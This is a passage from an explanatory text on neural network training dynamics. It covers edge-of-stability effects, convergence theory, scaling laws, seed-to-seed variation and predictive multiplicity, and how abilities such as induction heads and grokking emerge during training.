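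This may be partly because they measured curvature in a way that does not suit Muon's steps. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a measure designed for such steps on language models of up to a billion parameters, trained with a version of Muon without momentum. This measure did level off near 2/η, but other signs of the edge of stability did not appear together. On a simple parabola, gradient descent stops lowering the loss at exactly the learning rate at which each step undoes the one before. Under Muon, the loss could stop falling from one step to the next even when successive steps were far from opposite. A developer therefore cannot assume that a theory of stability for one optimiser also holds for another.

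### What theory proves about very wide networks

Convergence proofs do exist for networks with enough units in each layer. They cannot rely on convexity, even close to a solution. As *Fit without fear* (2021) explains, the perfect solutions of such a network form curved sets, like the curve ab = 1, and these are incompatible with a convex surface. The proofs use a weaker requirement, a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

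½|∇L|² ≥ μL

Here μ is a positive constant. The condition means that the surface can be level only where the loss is zero, which rules out bad minima and saddles. If the curvature never exceeds β and the learning rate is at most 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)|∇L|², and therefore

L(t+1) ≤ (1 − ημ)L(t)

Each training step reduces the loss by at least a fixed percentage, so the loss approaches zero. The parameter updates also shrink fast enough for the parameters to converge.

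In the two-weight network, ½|∇L|² equals (a² + b²)L. The condition therefore holds with μ = 1 everywhere except within a distance of 1 from the saddle at (0, 0), even though the surface is not convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that wide networks satisfy the condition on most of the parameter space, and that this explains why gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach a global minimum.

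Width helps because of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small training step for one example changes the predictions for all the others. With squared error, μ can be as large as the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. For the two-weight network, the matrix is the single number a² + b². A network with m hidden units works in the same way:

output = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)x / √m

If the weights start at random with a typical size of 1, the kernel is about 2. When m is 10,000, gradient descent only has to move each weight by about 0.005 to change the slope of the line by 1. The kernel hardly changes over this distance, so it stays well above zero and the loss must go to zero. The theorem guarantees that each run reaches a minimum, but runs that start from different random weights reach different minima, each near its own starting weights.

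Practical networks depart from this theory in three ways. In the limit of infinite width, the curvature barely changes during training, whereas the sharpness of ordinary networks can grow several hundredfold. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness grew less in wider networks, but still grew dramatically in standard designs. The proof also requires a learning rate of at most 1/β, which a run at the edge of stability exceeds. Finally, the theory assumes that the network can fit its data perfectly. OLMo-2 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens, more than 500 per parameter, and no model can be certain of the next word in every text, so a language model's loss cannot converge to zero.

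Another theory of wide networks, the mean-field approach, follows the distribution of the weights instead of each individual weight. According to *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019), earlier researchers had shown that the output of such a network converges, but not that the distribution of its weights does. The paper proves that the distribution also converges under a form of gradient descent with added noise and a penalty, although the noise keeps each individual weight moving.

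### Weights that do not settle

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network's weights need not reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, even when the training loss has stabilised. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the weights have stopped changing. The run that alternates between (1.12, 1.12) and (0.81, 0.81) is a small example. Its gradient never approaches zero, but its long-run behaviour is easy to describe because it spends half its time at each point.

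*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) takes a statistical view of training. The long-run averages of a network's weights may depend on where training began, but some quantities that depend only on the network's predictions can settle into the same distribution from any starting point. This may be enough to explain how often a model makes a certain kind of error. It does not explain why the finished model made one particular error, since that may depend on when the run stopped.

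Irregular training can also be efficient. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained their digit classifier on the full dataset at different learning rates. Low rates gave smooth progress, intermediate rates gave irregular progress that still converged, and very high rates prevented learning. At some rates, two runs whose starting weights differed by no more than 0.00000001 moved apart exponentially. The classifier reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest passes through the data at a learning rate of around 7.5. At that rate, almost every starting position began to show this sensitivity, which made the final weights very hard to predict.

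### How large runs end

Developers of large language models usually decide in advance how much computing power or data to use, and plan the learning rate to match, rather than training until the gradient vanishes. The learning rate typically rises during a short warm-up, stays high or declines slowly, and ends close to zero. By then the weights barely move because the steps are tiny, even if the gradient is still large.

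The end point of training can be arbitrary, as Kalra and colleagues' account of OLMo-2 7B shows. After 2,000 warm-up steps, the learning rate followed a curve that would have reached a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens, but the developers ended this phase at 4 trillion. They later trained the model on more selective text while lowering the rate linearly to zero. To explain why the model has these weights, one needs to know the schedule and the cut-off point as well as the data.

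Lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss abruptly, even after the loss has been flat for a long time. If the alternating run of the two-weight network switches from a rate of 1.1 to 0.5, its average loss of 0.043 falls almost to zero within two steps. The loss had been flat because the steps were too large, and the network could still improve substantially.

The loss in the middle of a run can mislead a developer who is choosing a learning-rate schedule. Chen and colleagues took checkpoints of language models with 22 million and 130 million parameters and continued training at a higher learning rate. The loss rose at first, but by the end of the planned decay it could be lower than if the rate had not been raised.

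The loss can also jump suddenly during training, which is called a loss spike. In the experiments at the edge of stability, a spike came from growing swings in a steep direction, and the network recovered without help. Large runs do not always recover so easily. Google saw about 20 spikes while training the language model PaLM in 2022. Each time, its engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. When they trained on the suspect batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred. The spikes therefore came from the combination of those batches with a particular state of the weights, rather than from the data alone.

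### Predicting the final loss

Developers can often predict a large network's final loss, although nobody can predict its final weights. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the planned size. In *Position*, an argument for studying how models change during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call these forecasts reasonably accurate. They report that AI companies use them to plan runs and to notice early when a run is going wrong.

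A well-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022. For a language model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, they estimated the final loss as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is not fully predictable. The other two are the loss added by having a limited model and limited data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 when the terms are added before rounding. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.02. The numbers in the formula apply only to similar models, text and training methods, so other developers have to fit their own.

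According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's loss on the company's own code from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction nearly matches the result on the report's chart, but OpenAI did not publish a figure for the error. Outsiders cannot run the same check on the company's 2026 loss series because it leaves out computing power.

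A small error in the forecast loss would also be hard to interpret. For the model with 70 billion parameters, a 1 per cent error would be about 0.02, as much as doubling the model's size would be expected to reduce the loss.

Scaling laws don't require knowing where on the error surface training will end. The formula doesn't include the random seed, starting point or data order, so it gives the same forecast for every run of a given size, whatever its final weights. Biderman and colleagues note some success in forecasting test scores as well, but consider forecasting biases, robustness and behaviour that affects safety an open challenge.

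## Why do repeated training runs give different models?

Two runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with nearly the same loss, which is why scaling laws can leave out the seed. But their weights differ, and the two models often give different answers to the same question.

### Sources of variation

Chance enters a training run in at least four ways:

- Starting parameters: developers start a network from random weights, because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and could never learn different things. The starting point affects which minimum training reaches.
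- Data order: each batch moves the weights in its own direction, and the effect of the next batch depends on where the last one left them.
- Random operations: dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers of image models also crop or flip the training pictures at random.
- Rounding: computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but it gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they compute in parallel, and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

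Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because reusing a seed repeats the random choices made during training but not the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers.

One source of variation, such as different starting weights, is enough to produce most of the difference between runs. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models from different starting weights. When they also varied the data order, the models disagreed only about 4 per cent more.

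A tiny difference can also be enough to separate two runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from the training of an image network, made two copies and slightly altered one. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to separate valleys of the error surface. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. The researchers did not test rounding errors separately. But in the digit classifier from the previous section, starting differences of 0.00000001 grew exponentially at some learning rates. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about that small, so rounding alone can probably separate two runs.

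### Different weights or different answers?

Different weights matter to users only if they lead to different predictions. Swapping hidden units, for example, rearranges the weights without changing any predictions. Two models with the same test score can still make different predictions. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they can disagree on up to 20 per cent of cases.

Kwok and colleagues checked whether their diverging copies had learned the same units in a different order. They rearranged the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the loss between the two stayed just as high. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed. A better matching method might still lower that loss, but the copies had probably learned different functions.

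### When is the outcome settled?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied how early in training an image network's outcome is determined. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and random changes to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two finished networks. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the networks as linearly connected, meaning that both had reached the same low-error region.

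When the copies trained separately from the very start, only a small network for handwritten digits passed this test. For the other networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But a 20-layer network passed if its copies shared the first 3 per cent of training, and a 50-layer network, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs, passed if its copies shared the first 20 per cent.

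Being in the same region does not guarantee the same predictions, since linearly connected networks can still disagree on individual cases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the predictions themselves, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. Their measure of disagreement is how much the loss falls when the models' predictions are combined, which is zero if the models always agree. Copies that share a fraction s of their training lose roughly this share of the disagreement between independent runs:

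0.857 × s^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31 per cent of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63 per cent. Early training therefore has a disproportionate influence, but the order of the later data still matters.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They showed that these models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

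In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a huge collection of images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 30 separate times on ImageNet. They then tested all the networks on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

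| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have used the scores on ordinary images to pick the most robust network, because they had little or no correlation with the scores on distorted images. Even with almost the same accuracy, two ResNet-50 networks typically disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures.

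D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in medical models. They fine-tuned a network ten times to detect eye disease in retinal images. The resulting models differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in their accuracy on particular skin types. This evidence is weaker because chance could explain most of the variation between groups, except possibly for one skin type.

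When a model is underspecified, the training data do not determine which patterns it learns, so one run may fail where another succeeds. A flaw in the data is a different problem. The pneumonia model learned a misleading pattern that was in the hospital's records, so a second run would probably have learned it too.

### Predictive multiplicity

When a model makes decisions about people, the choice between equally good models can change the decision someone receives. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) defined two measures of this effect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both compare a baseline model with every competing model whose error rate is at most slightly higher.

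- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developers replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

The earlier problem with two switches, where the answer is yes when exactly one is on, is an extreme case. With 25 examples of each combination, a straight boundary can classify at most 75 of the 100 examples correctly, and four different sets of predictions reach that maximum. Any two of them disagree on 50 examples, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent, because for every example one of the four disagrees with the others.

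Marx and colleagues applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. The task was to predict which defendants would be arrested again. The best linear model was wrong for 32.7 per cent of people in the training data. Among linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, one changed 17 per cent of the predictions. About 9 per cent of people went from a correct prediction to a wrong one and about 8 per cent went the other way, so the error rate hardly changed. The ambiguity was 44 per cent.

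Across eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. Ambiguity also differed between groups in a version of COMPAS about violent crime, where it was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

These figures describe the worst case. Marx and colleagues searched systematically for models that disagreed with the baseline, and they minimised the number of mistakes directly, which is not a convex problem. When they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, the ambiguity on COMPAS was only 10 per cent and the discrepancy 7 per cent. Each of those regressions has a convex loss, so repeating it would normally give the same model, and the variation came from the developers' choice of penalty rather than from chance.

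Nobody can search through all the competing neural networks, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) estimates ambiguity and discrepancy from a sample of 100, which can miss conflicts. Both measures were still high on three datasets, including COMPAS. In most cases, the networks gave similar scores to each possible answer, so a small change in the scores could reverse the decision.

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described a "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman was concerned about explanations, because two models can make the same predictions but rely on different inputs, as in the earlier example of two departments that both record x. A lender who explains a refusal by citing one model's weights may be describing a choice between models rather than a fact about the applicant.

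### Repeated runs of language models

Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) extended an existing family of open models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

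Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar between seeds, except for two outlier runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance. The runs also became similarly good at representing linguistic information such as parts of speech and the names of people and places.

Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, two models with that kappa would pick the same option 62.5 per cent of the time.

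The models can grow less alike even as they improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of the ten runs at each model size. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became more similar because they were all learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, they ended further apart than before training.

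Even the final loss can vary from run to run. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary training recipe with different seeds. Five ended with a loss between 2.94 and 2.98, and the other three at 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68.

Larger models vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters. The loss was fairly stable, but accuracy differed greatly on many tests, even when only the starting weights changed. Accuracy was stable in PolyPythias, but the two studies had different purposes. Differences between seeds may be small compared with the gain from a much larger model, yet large enough to hide the effect of a design change.

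*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model being trained to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at a similar length, but the share of cases in which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training recipes the researchers compared.

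Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model sizes, covering several families of language models, some with billions of parameters. A tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by only about 17 to 37 per cent, depending on the family. Some of the pairs they compared also differed in their training data or recipe, so not all of this disagreement is due to chance. The avoidable part of the loss fell faster than disagreement did, so disagreement probably accounts for a growing share of it. Calculating that share requires an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which is uncertain.

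### Clusters of behaviour

Runs sometimes fall into distinct groups. Suppose a model learns to recognise correctly nested brackets, but every incorrect example in its training data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It could learn to check the nesting or just to count the brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers for "))((".

Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that random variation can produce such clusters of generalisation behaviour when models are close to acquiring a new ability. They also cite studies that link the clusters to separate valleys of the error surface and to different internal mechanisms. An average over seeds would be misleading here because it might describe a model that no run produces.

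The parts of a model that do a particular job can also vary. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier words, in nine runs of the smallest Pythia model. Some heads help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, and Biderman and colleagues report that the layers containing the most important of these heads differed between seeds. They also cite a study of models at different sizes and stages of training, in which the broad mechanism stayed the same while the individual components changed. However, the clusters show that broad mechanisms are not always stable.

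### What a single model can show

Suppose researchers discover that a deployed chatbot gives bad advice when a question contains a double negative. They can confirm the weakness by testing the chatbot, but those tests can't show whether the same training method would usually produce it. The training data may make the weakness almost inevitable, or the weakness may have appeared only in this run.

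Repeated runs can separate these possibilities, but a few runs cannot give a precise answer. If a share p of all possible runs has the weakness, the chance that n runs all have it is pⁿ. For p = 0.74 and n = 10, this is about 5 per cent. So even if all ten runs had the weakness, as many as a quarter of all possible runs could be free of it.

Training ten models on the same data with different seeds shows only how much the seed matters. A different selection of web pages might remove the weakness from every run. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat the details of each run as noise. This is reasonable when studying the training method, but not when explaining one model's decision about one person.

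The tools for inspecting a model can also add variation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into understandable features. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders with different starting weights found different features, so a feature may reflect the autoencoder's training run rather than the model's.

### Ensembles and other remedies

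One remedy is to train an ensemble of several models and average their predictions. If the predictions vary independently between runs, averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation by about two thirds. But training and running ten models takes ten times as much computation as one, and averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

Developers could instead spend the money on one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three models with single models on the same total budget. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The researchers also tested a cheaper kind of ensemble, in which they froze a late checkpoint and trained only small additions to its weights. These copies disagreed two to four times less than copies with fully trainable weights. Such an ensemble can appear to have low uncertainty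 simply because its members share most of their training.

A developer can also withhold a decision when near-equal models conflict and pass the case to a person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the share of withheld decisions would then equal the ambiguity. For the linear models on COMPAS, that would be 44 per cent of people, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating the decision. Marx and colleagues suggest that developers might instead give people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not deploy a model at all.

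D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behaviour that users need. A hospital could train ten models and choose the one that works best with its own cameras. This requires suitable test data, and it protects only against problems that someone has thought to test for.

At a minimum, researchers can report how much their results vary between seeds, but reliable comparisons need many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the model. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

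The formula for shared training makes it possible to estimate the disagreement between independent runs with less compute. Ten copies that share the first half of training take as much compute as 5.5 full runs instead of ten. They should show about 37 per cent of that disagreement, so dividing the measured disagreement by 0.37 estimates the full amount. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the formula only to small byte-level models, and it may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

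## How do a model's abilities form during training?

Models trained with different random seeds end up with different weights and often give different answers, but they tend to acquire their abilities in a similar order. Researchers study this order as part of training dynamics, the changes in a model's parameters, internal structure and behaviour during training. They want to know why a model developed a behaviour, which may not be clear from its final weights.

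### Following a run and changing it

One method is to follow a single training run through its checkpoints. Researchers test each checkpoint for an ability, look inside it for the structure that might produce the ability, and note when each appears. The order can rule out some explanations, because a structure that forms after an ability cannot have produced it. If the two appear together, the structure may have produced the ability, or a third change may have produced both.

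The other method is to change the training conditions and compare the resulting runs, which can reveal effects that watching one normal run cannot. In the cleanest version, researchers copy one checkpoint and change a single factor, such as the data, in some of the copies. They can attribute a difference between the copies to that factor if it is larger than the differences that changing the data order usually causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by Achille and colleagues in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, but equally poor data later did not.

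Researchers can also switch off part of a finished model to test whether an ability depends on that part. This doesn't show whether the ability first arose because the part formed.

### Simple statistics first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that stochastic gradient descent seems to first learn an essentially linear classifier and make it more complex over time. The paper left open how to measure complexity. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposed an answer based on the data, in which networks first use averages, then covariances (how pairs of inputs vary together), and only later more complicated relationships. This tendency is called distributional simplicity bias. For example, a network might first separate ships from frogs because photographs of ships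 are bluer on average.

Researchers trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained copies with the same starting weights on three imitations of the collection. The crudest imitation matched the averages and covariances of each class in the real photographs but was otherwise random. For about 50 steps, the network trained on it classified real photographs as well as the network trained on CIFAR-10 did. The networks trained on the two more realistic imitations did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

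The two networks could be equally accurate while using different statistics, so Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real photographs and testing them on artificial ones. They edited pictures of one class as little as possible to match the averages and covariances of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited pictures to the second class. A network that ignored the edits would have assigned well below 10 per cent to it. Later in training the edits had much less effect, so the networks had come to use other information.

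In text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of n-grams, which are short sequences of words. When a model predicts the word after "the house has three", the one-word statistic for "bedrooms" is how common it is overall. The two-word statistic is how often it follows "three", and the three-word statistic is how often it follows "has three".

Belrose and colleagues generated text from the one-token and two-token statistics of the Pythia language models' training data and measured the models' loss on it at each checkpoint. The loss on one-token text reached its first low point before the loss on two-token text, both between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models, they later fell again, apparently because these models had learned to infer the text's unusual statistics from its earlier tokens.

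*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. During training, the models' probabilities correlated most strongly with one-word statistics first, then with two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. The order was the same across model sizes. It was also the same in transformers, the usual design for language models, and in two quite different designs, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of transformers.

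In 18 of these runs, covering all three designs and six seeds, the probabilities given to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. Pythia models with different seeds agree only moderately on multiple-choice answers, which is compatible with this result because models can agree about which words are likely and still differ when two answers are almost equally probable.

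Word frequency, n-gram statistics and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' probabilities. Any good predictor of text will usually give common sequences a high probability, so this does not show that the models store tables of n-grams.

A small network suggests one reason for the order. Suppose two unrelated inputs affect the answer, with correct slopes of 1 and ¼, and each input has its own pair of weights:

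L = ½(a₁b₁ − 1)² + ½(a₂b₂ − ¼)²

When all weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first slope gets halfway to its correct value in 72 steps and the second in about 250. At first, each pair of weights grows at a rate proportional to its correct slope, so the network learns the stronger pattern first. Each pair also starts on the same kind of plateau as the two-weight network, so its slope rises suddenly even though the training procedure doesn't change.

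Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones. In natural data, the frequent patterns may usually also be the simple ones. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart using artificial data in which a complicated pattern is more common than a simple one.

### Induction heads

Some abilities appear over a short part of training. The best-studied example involves induction heads, which help language models continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains "Mrs" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

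Predicting "Dursley" after the second "Mrs" in a text that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also contains the information that "Mrs" came before. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the later head attends to the position with this information and raises the probability of "Dursley". Unlike a table of word sequences, this method works for names that never occurred in the training data.

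*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured when in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, develops during training. It compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. The gap grew to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 49 per cent higher at the 500th position than at the 50th.

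To find the induction heads, they gave the models random tokens followed by an exact repetition, and recorded which heads attended to the token that should come next. These heads formed in the same period, when the total loss also had a small bump that no scheduled change in the learning rate explained. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

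Induction heads and in-context learning developed at the same point in training across dozens of models, but the researchers had only 15 checkpoints for the large ones. The models might also have learned to combine information across layers at this point, which could have produced both induction heads and other forms of in-context learning.

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the models. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing what it is looking for with a list of numbers at each position, called a key. They mixed each key with the one before it:

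new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a value between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a head can find the word after "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning, models with one layer should now make the jump too, and deeper models might make it sooner. Both happened. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

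This is strong evidence for small models. For large ones, most of the evidence is correlational, and the mechanism may change after it forms. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which language models came to rely less on induction heads as they memorised tasks in their weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes artificial tasks on which in-context learning itself faded while the training loss was still falling.

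An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. If accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 per cent, and errors are independent, the score rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability came from scoring methods like this. But this does not explain the onset of induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues measured the jump in the loss, which has no such threshold.

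A model can also change sharply without a sharp change in any one part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the jump, so a search for a single responsible head would have failed.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this with small transformers trained on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which wraps around to 3.

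Their best-known experiment used division on a clock with 97 hours. The researchers trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest, representing each number only as an arbitrary symbol. Accuracy on the training problems became almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other problems improved very little before step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

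The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On another task, when the training set contained about a quarter of all problems, removing one percentage point of the problems increased the typical time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the two accuracies rose roughly together.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small transformer performs clock addition after grokking. The transformer turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which points the same way as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The transformer uses several such rotations, each with its own frequency.

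Knowing the method, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the frequencies that matter in the finished network remain.
- Excluded loss is the loss when researchers remove exactly those frequencies.

Both changed steadily before accuracy on new problems rose, so the rotation method was already developing during the long period in which the network seemed to make no progress. Accuracy rose when the method was nearly complete and the network lost its memorised answers.

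Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They did this by controlling the size of the starting weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The long delay seen in grokking is therefore not an inevitable part of learning arithmetic. The survey warns that these experiments differ greatly from the pretraining of language models, for example in how often a model sees each example, and that nobody has shown that the numbers apply to pretraining.

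### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss curve

The total loss averages over many abilities, so it may fall smoothly even if each ability appears suddenly. In the example with slopes of 1 and ¼, the loss falls in two visible steps. With thousands of patterns of different strengths, the steps would overlap and look like a smooth curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate such steps. It divides each change in the loss by training example and by direction in the space of parameters. For example x and a training step Δθ, the change is approximately

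ΔL(x) ≈ Σ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

where the sum runs over a set of chosen directions b. Suppose a step moves the parameters by 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in another, and the slopes of the loss for this example are −0.5 and 0.1. The contributions are −0.05 and 0.02, so the loss falls by 0.03. The total hides the fact that one movement helped and the other hurt.

The researchers choose the directions in which the error surface curves most strongly at successive checkpoints, and add a correction for the curvature. They discard directions where movement does not lower the average loss over the run, since that movement may only be the weights bouncing across a valley. They then add up the contributions over time and group examples whose curves have a similar shape.

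The test used a model with 9 million parameters, trained to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry. For example, in 347 + 285, 7 + 5 makes 12, so the model has to write 2 and add 1 to the next column. The table compares four ways of grouping the digits. A breakthrough counts as late if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

| Quantity used to group the digits | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
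|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss due to each weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Change in loss due to each direction (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, which forms separate groups for each direction and so has more chances to find a pure group. But one of the first two directions already produced a group with 90 per cent carries, so the result is probably not just luck.

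Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. The groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand. The method also requires frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment) and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so they have tried it only on small models.

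### Dividing training into stages

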